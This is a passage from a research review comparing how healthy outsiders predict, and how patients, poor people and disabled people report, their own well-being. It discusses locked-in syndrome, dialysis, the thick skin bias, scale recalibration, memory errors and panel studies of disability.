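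The patients rated their well-being from −5, as bad as the worst period of their lives, to +5, as good as the best period before the syndrome. Bruno and colleagues chose these anchors to discourage patients from rating their lives relative to other patients' or "given the circumstances". They classified 47 of the 65 patients as happy because they gave ratings of 0 or above. The median rating was +3 in this group and −4 among the other 18. Counting 0 as happy is generous, since it means halfway between the best and worst times of one's life, but +3 is well above that. If the nostalgia effect makes these patients remember their best years as better than they were, they would rate the present lower, so some may be better off than their answers suggest.

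The 18 unhappy patients had a median score of −4, close to the worst they had ever felt. Averaging the whole sample would suggest a moderately contented group and miss these patients. The happy and unhappy patients did not differ noticeably in income, religion or whether they lived at home. The unhappy patients had more anxiety, had spent less time locked in and were less likely to have recovered any speech.

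About 55 per cent of the respondents had recovered some speech and 70 per cent some movement in their limbs. An outsider who imagines being permanently able to communicate only by blinking is imagining a worse condition than most of these patients had.

Bruno and colleagues also asked whether patients would want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped, and 58 per cent said no. Only half of the happy patients wanted resuscitation, compared with 14 per cent of the unhappy ones. Bruno and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the happy patients' answers harder to interpret. A patient could be content with life as it is and still refuse resuscitation for fear of surviving with further brain damage. But some may have been less attached to their lives than a rating of +3 suggests. The survey had no comparison group, so we don't know how many healthy people of the same age would refuse. Only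 4 of the 59 patients who answered a question about euthanasia said they wanted it.

The survey collected no predictions from outsiders either. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reports that earlier studies found patients' quality of life to be better than caregivers and relatives assumed. Caregivers and relatives know far more about the condition than strangers do, so their mistakes can't simply be due to never having met anyone who has it.

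### Selection and scale use

The results of such surveys depend heavily on who answers. The 47 happy patients were 72 per cent of those Bruno and colleagues analysed but only 28 per cent of those they invited. The true figure for the association could be anywhere from 28 per cent, if everyone else invited was unhappy, to 89 per cent, if everyone else was happy. Neither extreme is likely, but Bruno and colleagues think most of the biases made the patients look happier than they were. Those who replied but left out the questions about well-being had more pain and less education than those who answered them. Patients also needed a helper to complete the form, and it can be hard to admit unhappiness to the person who cares for you.

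The link between happiness and time spent locked in has the same weakness. Patients may adapt over the years, but unhappy patients may also die sooner, which would leave the long-term survivors happier as a group. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a follow-up of 39 locked-in patients between 2007 and 2013, in which nearly three quarters reported a stable or improved quality of life. This makes it less likely that earlier deaths among unhappy patients explain the whole link, although anyone who died before 2013 could not answer the second survey.

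Riis and colleagues faced a similar problem, because only 35 per cent of the eligible patients they approached agreed to take part. To check whether more cheerful patients had been likelier to volunteer, they asked many of those who had declined to rate their average mood in a typical week. About four fifths answered, and their average was 0.74, almost the same as the participants' measured mood. That is reassuring, but a single rating of a typical week is a cruder measure than 39 answers spread over seven days, and many of the patients who left the form blank said they were too tired to fill it in. The researchers also excluded patients who had dementia or were blind or deaf, and they could not question anyone who had died or given up dialysis.

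Another concern about the dialysis study is that patients missed 28 per cent of the prompts and healthy people missed 22 per cent. If patients ignored the device when they felt wretched, their average mood ratings would be too high. But people who answered fewer prompts did not report better moods in either group.

Even in a perfect sample, patients and healthy people might use the scale differently. Riis and colleagues doubt that such recalibration, for example patients lowering their standards, explains their results. It is unlikely to explain away the healthy people's error of 1.08 points, because patients would have to be marking their moods more than a whole level too high on average, so that "slightly pleasant" meant what healthy people call "neutral" or worse. But recalibration could easily make patients seem better adapted than they are, since a shift of only a quarter of a level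 would be enough to hide a real difference in mood larger than the one the study was designed to detect.

### Mood and satisfaction in poverty

Outsiders make a similar error about people with little money. In *Would You Be Happier If You Were Richer?*, Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2006) asked working women in Texas how much of the previous day they had spent in a bad mood, and had them estimate how much time people in various circumstances typically spend in a bad mood.

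| Percentage of time in a bad mood | Reported | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Household income below $20,000 | 32.0 | 57.7 |
| Household income above $100,000 | 19.8 | 25.7 |
| Women over 40, alone | 21.4 | 41.1 |
| Women over 40, married | 23.1 | 27.9 |
| Closely supervised at work | 36.5 | 64.3 |
| Not closely supervised at work | 19.1 | 22.3 |
| No health insurance | 26.6 | 49.7 |
| Excellent benefits | 22.2 | 19.2 |

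The women correctly predicted that people on low incomes would spend more of their time in a bad mood than people on high incomes, but they predicted a gap of 32 percentage points, and the gap in women's own reports was 12. Their predictions were much more accurate for the better-off person in each pair than for the worse-off one, as the focusing illusion would predict if a hardship draws more attention than its absence.

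This comparison is weaker than the one for dialysis. The predictions came from the whole group, including women who were themselves poor or uninsured, so not all the forecasters were outsiders. The reports covered a single working day, whereas the predictions were about how people typically feel. And all the low-income women who reported their mood had jobs. If the forecasters pictured someone out of work and behind on the rent, they may have misjudged whom the researchers meant rather than how poverty feels. The reported figures included time spent feeling "a little low or irritable", but that broad definition should have raised them, so it can't explain why the predictions were higher.

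How strongly income is related to well-being also depends on how researchers measure well-being. Among 745 women in Columbus, Ohio, Kahneman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between household income and satisfaction with life. The correlation fell to 0.20 for the share of time the women said they spent in a good mood, and to 0.06 for how happy they had felt during each episode of the previous day, weighted by how long it lasted. They explain the pattern partly by the focusing illusion. When people are asked about their life as a whole, they think about where they stand relative to others, which they seldom do during everyday activities.

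People living with illness, poverty or loss may feel better than outsiders predict, but it doesn't follow that their feelings are the better guide to how their lives are going. A woman who can't afford to fix her teeth or visit her sister may enjoy her breakfast as much as anyone and still be right to think her life lacks something. An outsider who overestimates her bad moods may still have a fair idea of what she would change.

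People in much deeper poverty also give different answers about different aspects of their lives. For *Making the Best of a Bad Situation* (2001), Biswas-Diener and Diener interviewed 83 slum residents, sex workers living in brothels, and homeless people in Calcutta. On average, the interviewees were slightly dissatisfied with their lives as a whole but satisfied with specific parts of them. Biswas-Diener and Diener suggest that strong social relationships may partly explain this.

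The Calcutta study concludes that slum dwellers are less satisfied than more affluent people but more satisfied than one might expect. The first claim rests on a comparison with other groups' answers, and the second on a guess about what readers expect. The guess is plausible, since the women in Texas badly misjudged people on low incomes, but living on a pavement in Calcutta is very different from living in a US household that earns under $20,000. Outsiders who expect misery might be more accurate about extreme poverty, because it causes more misery.

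### The thick skin bias

Outsiders may instead underestimate how badly a particular misfortune would affect a poor person. Cheek and Shafir (2020), in *The thick skin bias in judgments about people in poverty*, asked people to read about Jordan. In one version, Jordan's family often struggled to pay for food and rent. In another, they had never had money troubles. Readers then rated, on a scale of 0 to 10, how badly Jordan would be affected by events ranging from an overcooked takeaway to a boss's insults and a heating failure in midwinter.

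In 18 studies, participants generally thought that the same events would hurt a poor person less than a better-off one. Cheek and Shafir call this the thick skin bias, because participants seemed to believe that hardship toughens people. Both professionals and the general public showed the bias.

| Raters | Poor Jordan | Rich Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 6.03 | 7.90 |
| Social workers and social work students | 6.27 | 7.64 |
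| Trainee therapists | 4.97 | 6.99 |
| Teachers, judging a ten-year-old (larger sample) | 6.47 | 7.26 |
| Representative US sample, events equally unexpected for rich and poor | 5.94 | 6.90 |

Cheek and Shafir tested several other explanations for the bias. The online participants gave a rating of 6.97 when they knew nothing about Jordan's finances, well above their rating for the poor Jordan, so a belief that rich people are delicate cannot fully explain the bias. Another group of readers expected good news, such as a compliment from a boss, to please the poor Jordan more than the rich one, which counts against the explanation that readers think poor people have weaker feelings in general. The bias also persisted with events that a separate group had judged equally unexpected for rich and poor, such as nearly being hit by a speeding car, so it cannot be fully explained by the idea that a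 misfortune hurts less when one sees it coming.

Readers showed the same bias about young children. They rated the effect of small setbacks, such as a classmate ignoring a greeting, at 5.70 for a poor five-year-old and 7.79 for a rich one. They also thought that even one year of poverty would toughen an adult who had grown up rich.

These experiments compare raters' judgments about poor and rich people with each other, not with those people's own reports. Cheek and Shafir did not measure how much a broken heater upsets poor and rich people, so the ratings alone can't show which judgments are wrong. They base their case that the belief in hardship's toughening effect is often false on earlier research, which found that repeated, uncontrollable stress tends to make people more vulnerable to new trouble. Mild adversity that people overcome can make them more resilient, but chronic poverty is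 rarely mild or easy to overcome. For example, people who have lived with noise for years still react to it physically, and poorer schoolchildren sleep worse than their richer classmates, apparently without getting used to noisy surroundings. Some of the ratings are also hard to defend on any view, because someone with money can go to a hotel when the heating breaks, while someone without it has to stay in the cold.

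The thick skin bias is compatible with the other findings because it concerns a different judgment. The women in Texas greatly overestimated how miserable poor people feel on an ordinary day, while Cheek and Shafir's readers apparently underestimated how much worse one more misfortune would make a poor person feel. Someone could make both mistakes by assuming that the poor are already so miserable that a broken heater hardly matters.

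The two lines of research conflict over adaptation. Healthy people who imagined being on dialysis underestimated how well they would get used to it, whereas Cheek and Shafir's readers overestimated how well poverty prepares people for new troubles. One reason may be that the healthy people thought about what they would lose from their present lives, while the readers judged someone else who had been poor from the start. No single tendency to exaggerate or belittle suffering explains both results, so we cannot predict which way people will be wrong just from knowing that they are outsiders.

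The bias can affect whom people try to help. *People believe sexual harassment and domestic violence are less harmful for women in poverty* (Cheek, Bandt-Law and Sinclair, 2023) reports four studies, with 3,052 participants in total, in which people thought harassment and abuse hurt poor women less than rich ones. This belief made them more inclined to neglect poor victims, although poorer women suffer such violence more often and more severely.

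### Pain and depression

Outsiders may also underrate a burden because they can't see it. In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients said they were in pain and that it affected their sleep, thinking and quality of life. Most of them had not told clinical staff, though 18 were receiving some treatment. Visitors can see paralysis but not pain, and a patient who can only blink may have to spell out a complaint letter by letter. A visitor could easily overestimate how much such a patient minds being unable to walk and not realize that their back hurts. The survey did not ask staff or relatives how much pain they thought the patients had, so it shows how such an error could arise but not how common it is.

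Outsiders' beliefs about who can bear pain may add to the problem. Cheek and Shafir describe experiments by Hoffman and Trawalter in which participants thought Black people would feel less pain than white people in the same situation, partly because they assumed Black people had been through more hardship. In their own exploratory study, Cheek and Shafir found that people also expected the poor to be less sensitive to physical pain than the rich.

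Depression directly impairs people's ability to enjoy things. Dialysis patients keep that ability, so they can adapt as their attention drifts to a meal or a conversation. A person whose mood had returned to its earlier level would no longer count as depressed in the ordinary sense, so the main reason for thinking that outsiders exaggerate the misery of dialysis does not apply to depression. Outsiders would probably underrate depression if they imagined it as a run of sad days that a good night's sleep or an evening with friends would relieve. This is a reason to take seriously the Happier Lives Institute's suspicion that people underestimate mental illness, though it rests on what depression is like rather than on measurements of what outsiders believe.

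The method that Riis and colleagues used could test how well healthy people predict the moods of depression. Researchers would ask people who had never been depressed to estimate how much of a week they would spend at each mood level if they were, and compare their answers with the moods that depressed people report when a device prompts them. Reports made in the moment would be especially useful because depressed people tend to remember the past as bleaker than it was. If healthy people predicted better moods than depressed people reported, they would be making the reverse of the usual error, and a health service that relied on their forecasts would spend too little on depression compared with dialysis.

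## Tests of whether insiders' ratings mean what they seem to mean

If illness has changed what insiders mean by a given rating, outsiders could be right about how insiders feel even though their predictions don't match insiders' ratings.

Suppose that Tom, who is healthy, and Maria, who has had lung disease for ten years, feel the same. Each rates their quality of life from 0 to 100. Tom takes 100 to mean the best life he can imagine, and answers 50. Maria takes 100 to mean the best life possible with her lungs, which Tom would rate at about 71. She answers 70, because 50 is about 70% of 71. If Tom predicts that Maria's quality of life is 50, he is right on his own scale, but a researcher who compares his prediction with her answer will record an error of 20 points.

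This is scale recalibration, and it can affect the bad end of a scale as well as the good end. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* repeats an example of someone who rated their chronic pain 7 out of 10, had a kidney stone, and afterwards rated the same chronic pain 5.

People do shift their standards in this way. *Are They Really That Happy?* (Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2008) describes a survey in which older adults rated their health higher when the top of the scale was perfect health "for someone your age" than when it was perfect health for a 20-year-old. When the scale mentioned no age, they apparently assumed their own.

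Interviews with patients suggest something similar. *Response shifting* reviews 14 such studies, ten of which reported signs of recalibration. Patients compared themselves with people in poorer health, or lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment. But someone who expects less may really be disappointed less often, in which case the higher rating reflects a better life. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* notes that such shifts can be seen as part of adapting and coping, and so as no cause for concern. But this does not resolve Maria's case, because she feels no better than Tom.

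### Clearer scales and different comparisons

If vague scales let insiders and outsiders judge by different standards, clearer scales should narrow the gap between their ratings. *Effect of Assessment Method on the Discrepancy between Judgments of Health Disorders* (Baron, Asch and colleagues, 2003) tested this in three web experiments on common disorders such as acne and arthritis. People who had a disorder tended to rate it as less severe than people without it did. Giving both groups more precise reference points did not shrink the gap and, if anything, widened it.

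The experiments also gave evidence against the focusing illusion as an explanation of the gap. If the illusion were the cause, the gap should shrink when people rate several aspects of life separately, but it again stayed the same or grew slightly.

On this evidence, vague scales explain none of the gap, so all of it must come from outsiders' mistakes or differences in values. However, people with acne have little reason to rethink what a good life is, so the result may not apply to people on dialysis. The gap also varied in size, and even in direction, across disorders.

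Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006), in *It must be awful for them*, examined how people's ratings of a condition are affected by their own health and by the other conditions they rate with it. They surveyed 159 lung disease patients and 196 prospective jurors in Philadelphia with no experience of lung disease. Some people rated the quality of life of one imaginary patient, who became breathless either only after extreme exertion, such as jogging three blocks, or even while sitting in a chair. Others rated five patients, from the mildest case to the most severe. The scale ran from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (perfect health).

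| Rating of the imaginary patient | Jurors | Lung patients |
|---|---|---|
| Mild case, rated alone | 54.9 | 70.3 |
| Severe case, rated alone | 39.1 | 41.6 |
| Difference between mild and severe, rated alone | 16 | 29 |
| Difference between mild and severe, rated among five | 45 | 67 |

If lung patients simply marked everything higher, they would have rated both cases higher than the jurors did by about the same amount. They rated the mild case 15 points higher, but the severe case only 2.5 points higher. They also didn't stretch the scale as Maria does. Multiplying the jurors' ratings by the factor that matches the patients' rating of the mild case would put the severe case at 50, but the patients put it at about 42.

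Lacey and colleagues had predicted this pattern from prospect theory, which holds that people judge a state as a gain or a loss from where they are now, and that each further step from that point matters less. Most of the patients were in health somewhere between the two cases, so the mild one looked like a clear gain and the severe one like a clear loss. To a healthy juror both were losses, and the severe case seemed only somewhat worse than the mild one. The study cannot show whether patients saw the two cases as further apart than jurors did or only rated them further apart.

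The effect of the other cases is more worrying for anyone who relies on such ratings. Jurors who saw all five cases rated the mild and severe ones 45 points apart instead of 16, although the descriptions were the same. Healthy people who read all five descriptions but rated only one gave similar answers, so the jurors were not merely spreading their answers out to fill the scale. Patients were influenced at least as much, even though they presumably knew how severe lung disease can become. An effect of this size could easily create or conceal a 15-point gap between patients and the public, so the study does not show how much of the gap comes from outsiders. Lacey and colleagues decline to say whose ratings are more accurate.

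### Ranking conditions against each other

The 2008 study used rankings to get around this problem. If Maria rates everything higher than Tom does, she will still put the conditions in the same order. Lacey and colleagues asked 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate 25 conditions from 0 (no better than death) to 100 (ideal). The list ranged from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down, and included a hated boss, a bad marriage and unemployment. Everyone also read and rated the same short descriptions of a lung condition and of diabetes. The researchers worked out each person's ranking from the ratings, and participants could review and change it.

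If recalibration explained the whole gap, patients would rate all the conditions higher than other people did but rank their own disease in the same place. If patients instead saw their own disease differently, they would rank it higher than other people did and rate the other conditions about the same.

The results fitted the second prediction. Both groups of patients rated and ranked their own disease higher than people with neither disease did. But lung patients' views of diabetes and diabetes patients' views of lung disease did not differ from those of people with neither disease. Across all 25 conditions, the three groups gave similar average ratings and used a similar range of the scale.

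This is good evidence against a general shift in how patients use numbers, but weaker evidence against a shift that affects only their own disease. A patient who rates her own illness leniently, or wants to seem to be coping, would also rank it higher while judging unemployment and dandruff as other people do. A real difference in values would have the same effect.

Participants also rated their own quality of life, which shows how much the two diseases might cost.

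| Quality of life (0 to 100) | Lung disease | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| People with neither disease, rating their own lives | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| All patients, rating their own lives | 73.0 | 78.5 |
| Patients whose condition was like the description, rating their own lives | 72.3 | 75.9 |
| People with neither disease, rating the description | 54.4 | 63.6 |

Patients whose lung disease was like the one described rated their lives about 10 points lower than people with neither lung disease nor diabetes rated theirs. People with neither disease rated life with the described lung disease 28 points lower than their own lives. For diabetes, the gaps were 7 and 19 points. So outsiders were right that illness lowers quality of life, but they seem to have exaggerated the loss nearly threefold.

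Patients who read a description of the lung condition rated it almost as harshly as outsiders did. The published test statistics imply a difference of only about 3 points. Outsiders' ignorance of life with the disease can therefore explain only a small part of the 18-point gap between their rating of 54 and the 72 that patients with a similar condition gave their own lives. Most of the gap seems to come from the difference between rating a description of an illness and rating a whole life that includes one. Perhaps the description makes even insiders forget everything else in their lives, or perhaps they judge their own lives more gently. For diabetes, by contrast, patients rated the description about 10 points higher than outsiders did, which accounts for most of a 12-point gap.

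Recalibration may also depend on the condition. Lacey, Loewenstein and Ubel (2011), in *Compared to what?*, asked 1,865 people to rate either diabetes or obesity, in some cases alongside other conditions. They found signs of recalibration for obesity but again not for diabetes.

Patients usually rate life with their condition higher than outsiders do, but this gap can be reversed for pain. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) expected outsiders to underestimate pain because it has no clear outward sign. *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy* reports that pain patients valued life with pain lower than other people did. If illness always led people to rate their own condition too generously, pain patients should have given higher values than outsiders, unless outsiders overrate life with pain even more.

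### Misremembered lives

Even people who have been both ill and healthy have to judge the difference by comparing their current state with their memory of the other.

Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 195 people who had been given a colostomy. Surgeons had since reversed the operation for 100 of them, restoring normal bowel function. These former patients placed a much lower value on life with a colostomy than current patients did, and about the same value as 567 members of the public did. Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients relied more on a theory that a colostomy must make life miserable than on memories of how they had felt. Healthy outsiders have the same theory, which would explain why former patients and the public gave similar answers.

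Another possible explanation is that former patients remember accurately and feel free to admit how bad life was, now that they no longer have to cope with it. Or their lives with a colostomy may really have been worse than current patients' lives are. Lacey and colleagues mention unpublished research by members of the same group, which found that the prospect of recovery may make it harder to adapt to a disability. Someone waiting for a reversal may spend months resenting a colostomy that another patient has accepted as permanent. The study compared different people, so it can't tell these explanations apart. It also doesn't show how much of the gap between current patients' ratings and the public's comes from the public's mistakes.

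A study of kidney transplants gives clearer evidence of faulty memory. In *Mispredicting and misremembering*, Smith, Jepson and colleagues (2008) found that patients' quality of life improved after a transplant, but that the patients overestimated the improvement and misremembered their lives before it. The improvement suggests that kidney failure does lower quality of life, even though dialysis patients' everyday moods seem close to those of healthy people.

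Insiders who misremember the past can still be right about the present, but they will misjudge how much their lives have changed. Suppose a woman would have rated her life at 65 before she fell ill and rates it at 60 now. If she remembers her old life as an 80, she will think illness lowered her rating by 20 points, when it lowered it by 5. If she remembers it as a 50, she will think her life has improved since she fell ill. Brickman's accident victims remembered being unusually happy before their injuries, so they may have overestimated their loss. "I am as happy as I ever was" is therefore weaker evidence of adaptation than two ratings, one made before the illness and one during it.

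Memory also complicates the then-test, a common test for recalibration. Researchers ask patients to rate an earlier period again by their present standards, then compare the answer with the rating the patients gave at the time. A difference might mean that the patients' standards have changed, or that they have forgotten how they felt.

Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout (2013), in *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, tried to separate the two with 44 people who had recently injured their spinal cords. The patients valued their health both on a line from death (0) to perfect health (1) and with the time trade-off. Recalibration should mainly affect ratings on the line, whereas poor memory or excessive optimism should affect both methods.

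| Average value (0 to 1) | Line | Time trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Health shortly before leaving rehabilitation | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Forecast, made then, of health after going home | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Health after going home | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Health before leaving, as recalled at home | 0.59 | 0.61 |

With the time trade-off, patients' average forecast and average recollection were almost exactly right. On the line, they expected to improve and later remembered improving, but their ratings had not risen. Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout tentatively conclude that the patients had recalibrated the line. If so, they recalibrated in the opposite direction from Maria. Health they had marked at 0.67 in the rehabilitation centre would have been marked at only 0.59 by the standards they used at home, perhaps because they now compared themselves with people who could walk. Their later ratings would then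 make their lives look worse than they were.

Despite the accurate averages, only 37 to 45 per cent of patients came within 0.1 of the right value. With the time trade-off, the large errors in each direction happened to balance out. Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout acknowledge that they had no direct evidence that the time trade-off resists recalibration. With only 44 patients, the study shows that recalibration is a plausible problem for simple rating scales, but not how large it is. It did not test outsiders' accuracy, since all the participants were already injured.

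### Cheerful answers and self-ignorance

Insiders may also give answers they know, or half know, are too positive, for instance to reassure their caregivers. *Whom should we ask?*, a review of arguments about who should value health states, adds that patients may be in denial about how poor their health is.

Riis and colleagues found little sign that dialysis patients exaggerated their cheerfulness to interviewers, since patients reported being about as cheerful when they answered on a handheld computer. Nearly all of healthy people's error about dialysis therefore remains, unless patients were so used to sounding cheerful that they also exaggerated on the computer.

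A deeper worry is that people may not know how happy they are. *What can we learn from happiness surveys?* quotes the psychologist Michael Argyle, who held that if people say they are happy, they are. Kahneman disagrees, but mainly because he thinks people remember their feelings badly. Asking how they feel now largely avoids that problem.

The philosopher Dan Haybron goes further, in a view quoted in *Introspective Insecurity*, and holds that introspection can miss even the broad character of what we are experiencing now. According to a review of his book *The Pursuit of Unhappiness*, he also thinks that happiness involves more than conscious feelings. A man might be tense for months and notice only when he goes on holiday and his shoulders drop. If a handheld computer had asked about his mood every 90 minutes, he might have sincerely answered "neutral" each time. In a blog post, Haybron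 (2007) discusses one reason many people don't take the science of happiness seriously, which is that its studies ask people how happy they are.

This matters for adaptation because people can stop noticing a feeling they still have. A woman who has been anxious about her illness for ten years may no longer notice the anxiety, and her ratings would rise just as they would if it had gone. Researchers can't distinguish these two cases with any test that relies on her own reports, however carefully they define the scale.

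But healthy people can misjudge their own feelings just as badly. Haybron's argument explains the gap only if illness makes people overrate their happiness more than healthy people do, and he would need separate evidence for that. His argument also gives no reason to trust outsiders more, since someone who can't tell how he feels today is unlikely to know how he would feel on dialysis.

In *Misimagining the unimaginable*, Ubel, Schwarz and colleagues (2005) reviewed possible errors on both sides and concluded that patients misreport their well-being and that healthy people mispredict the emotional effects of illness and disability. The ranking study, which Ubel and two of those co-authors published with others three years later, makes it less likely that patients misreport by marking everything too high, but they may still be too generous about their own lives or misremember their past. An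 error by patients also wouldn't mean that outsiders were right. If patients rated their lives 5 points too high and outsiders rated them 13 points too low, the outsiders' error would account for most of the 18-point gap.

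## Studies that follow people through disability, poverty and bereavement

A woman who rates her life 6 out of 10 after an accident may have rated it 6 beforehand too, or 9. A single interview cannot show which, and her memory may be wrong. Panel studies avoid this problem by interviewing the same people every year, usually about many subjects. Over time, some of them become disabled, fall into poverty or lose a husband or wife, and researchers can compare their answers from before and after.

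The answers people gave before a misfortune matter because some people are more likely than others to suffer one. In the British Household Panel Survey, people who never reported a disability rated their life satisfaction at about 5.3 out of 7, and people who reported one every year rated it at about 4.3. But Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, found that people who became disabled during the survey had averaged only about 4.8 in the two years beforehand. Some were probably ill already, and disability is more common among people with other disadvantages. In a one-off comparison, up to half a point of the gap could therefore be dissatisfaction that was there before the disability.

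General surveys also avoid telling people that the researchers are interested in their illness. *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being*, a review by the psychologist Richard Lucas, describes an experiment in which patients with Parkinson's disease reported lower life satisfaction when they were told the study was about Parkinson's than when they were told it was about the general population.

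Panel studies still lose people who drop out or die, and those who remain may change how they use the rating scale. Most panels also measure life satisfaction rather than everyday mood.

### Disability

Happiness researchers long assumed that genes largely fix a person's well-being and that people adapt quickly and completely to any change, according to *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*. In 2007, Lucas tested this assumption for disability, using the British panel and a German one with almost 40,000 members. In the German panel, 679 people became disabled, and Lucas could follow them for an average of seven years both before and after onset. In the British panel, 272 people became disabled, with about three and a half years of answers before onset and five after.

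Satisfaction with life fell when people became disabled, by estimates ranging from 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, and recovered little afterwards. Someone who starts at the average and falls by one standard deviation ends up less satisfied than about five people in six. Hiller (2023) reports in *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?* that Germans with a mild disability became only slightly less satisfied, while the satisfaction of those with a severe disability fell by more than one standard deviation. Lost jobs and lower incomes explained a small part of the decline. After allowing for them, Lucas found disabled people half a standard deviation below their own earlier level, with no sign of adaptation.

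Oswald and Powdthavee used the same two surveys and found that people did adapt, though only in part. In the British data they counted people as disabled if they said that they were unable to work because of long-term sickness or disability. Those who could still do housework, climb stairs, dress themselves and walk for ten minutes counted as moderately disabled, and the rest as severely disabled. To measure adaptation, Oswald and Powdthavee fitted an equation of this form:

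satisfaction = aD + pP + b(D × P) + other influences

D is 1 in a year when the person is disabled and 0 otherwise, and P is the share of the previous three years they spent disabled. Someone who has just become disabled has a P of 0, so the effect on their satisfaction is a. For someone who was also disabled throughout the previous three years, P is 1 and the effect is a + p + b. For moderate disability, the estimates were −0.407 for a, −0.055 for p and 0.266 for b, so the initial loss of 0.41 points had shrunk by about half, to 0.20, after three years.

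| Effect on life satisfaction (1 to 7) | Newly disabled | Disabled for the previous three years too | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate disability, fixed effects | −0.41 | −0.20 | 52% |
| Severe disability, fixed effects | −0.60 | −0.41 | 32% |
| Moderate disability, random effects | −0.63 | −0.77 | none |
| Severe disability, random effects | −0.96 | −1.06 | none |

The lower half of the table uses the same people and the same answers but shows no adaptation. A fixed-effects estimate compares each person only with themselves in other years, while a random-effects estimate also uses differences between people. If those who stay disabled for years were less satisfied with life to begin with, a random-effects estimate will attribute some of that lower satisfaction to their long disability and so hide any recovery. Oswald and Powdthavee think this probably explains their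 disagreement with Lucas, whose method was closer to random effects, but they could not be sure.

Fixed-effects models suit the question better because they compare people with themselves over time, which is the purpose of following them. Even so, the amount of recovery is uncertain. Oswald and Powdthavee, who call their calculations illustrative, found that the estimated recovery from severe disability doubled to more than 60 per cent when they restricted the analysis to people who stayed in the survey throughout.

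Sixty-one newly disabled people had given at least five consecutive years of ratings. Their average satisfaction dropped from about 4.8 to 3.7 in the year of onset and had risen to 4.1 two years later. Among the few disabled by an accident, satisfaction fell by nearly two points and recovered slightly more than half of that within two years.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that people are less satisfied years after becoming disabled than they were before, and that severe disability lowers satisfaction more than moderate disability does. They differ on how much of the initial loss fades, with one finding that a third or a half does and the other that hardly any does.

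Scale recalibration could make the recovery look larger than it was, or smaller if disabled people come to rate their lives more harshly, as the patients with spinal cord injuries may have done. Oswald and Powdthavee argue that a lasting loss is hard to reconcile with disabled people fundamentally changing how they use the scale, but the loss shows only that any such change was incomplete. They also found a recovery in answers to a questionnaire about psychiatric distress. This supports the view that the recovery was real, but the questionnaire asks people to compare themselves with how they usually feel, which may itself change after years of disability.

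The economist Ricardo Pagán-Rodríguez found that German men of working age fully recovered their overall satisfaction with life within five years of becoming disabled, but not their satisfaction with their health. Hiller gives two reasons to discount the full recovery. Pagán-Rodríguez did not require people to remain disabled beyond the first year after onset, and 63 per cent of the sample counted as disabled only because they had reported poor health two years running, which means many of them may have got better.

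Later studies mostly agree that the onset of disability or illness lowers well-being, and that the size of the drop varies. Poole (2022), a doctoral thesis on British adults of working age, found that severity most influenced how much well-being changed. In Kohler and Vanhoutte (2025), *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?*, more than 3,500 older Europeans who had no difficulty with everyday tasks, such as dressing, developed difficulty with at least one. Their satisfaction with life fell substantially, as did their scores on separate measures of mood and of purpose and control. *Chronic disease onset and wellbeing development* (2023) found that when people developed a chronic disease, their satisfaction with their health fell about twice as far as their satisfaction with life. An outsider who thinks only about the disease might expect both to fall by the same amount.

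How well people adapt to disability also depends on their personality. *Personality Prior to Disability Determines Adaptation* (2011) used a survey that had measured people's personalities before 307 of them became disabled. After four years of disability, moderately agreeable people were 0.32 standard deviations more satisfied with life than moderately disagreeable people, so the average loss is a poor guide to what any one person will go through.

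### Why disabled people are less satisfied on average

Hiller's review responds to the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who holds that disability does not by itself make people worse off, though living in a society that treats disabled people badly may. Hiller looked for studies published since 2000 that compared the well-being of disabled and non-disabled people in Western countries, found ten, and added research on thirteen particular conditions. Hiller concluded that disabled people have lower well-being on average, that the difference lasts, and that social barriers probably don't explain all of it. Hiller also concluded that most disabled people in rich countries live good lives.

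The conclusion about barriers is the hardest to establish. Emerson and colleagues (2020) found that social factors accounted for 73 per cent of the difference in well-being between disabled and non-disabled people in Britain. But some social disadvantages follow from the condition itself, so the 73 per cent doesn't measure the effect of barriers alone. Hiller, for example, has missed social events because of chronic migraines and doubts that any arrangement of society could have prevented this. The unexplained 27 per cent, in turn, may include barriers that the survey didn't measure, such as strangers' condescension.

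Comparisons between countries have similar limits. Van Campen and van Santvoort (2013) found that disabled people had lower emotional well-being in all 21 European countries they studied. Even in Finland, where disabled people fared best, they were about half a standard deviation below average. The gap tended to be smaller in richer countries with more generous support, which suggests social conditions matter a good deal. But low vitality accounted for more of the gap than work or social contacts did, and laws can't prevent exhaustion. The vitality finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study counted people as disabled if illness hampered their daily activities, and many such people will be tired by definition.

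Research on particular conditions strengthens Hiller's case. Multiple sclerosis disrupts people's sleep, and rheumatoid arthritis causes pain. Better treatment and more flexible employers would help with both, but ramps and tolerant bosses do not stop joint pain.

Hiller's more cheerful conclusion also depends on severity. In an American survey by Mehnert and colleagues (1990), more than two thirds of disabled people were satisfied with their lives, but the proportion was 86 per cent among people with slight disabilities and 49 per cent among those with very severe ones. In Britain, people who had been seriously disabled for at least four years rated their lives at 4.16 out of 7 on average. Hiller points out that this is above the scale's midpoint of 4, but only just. These figures contradict the idea that most disabled lives are miserable, but they are weak evidence that most severely disabled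 people are doing well.

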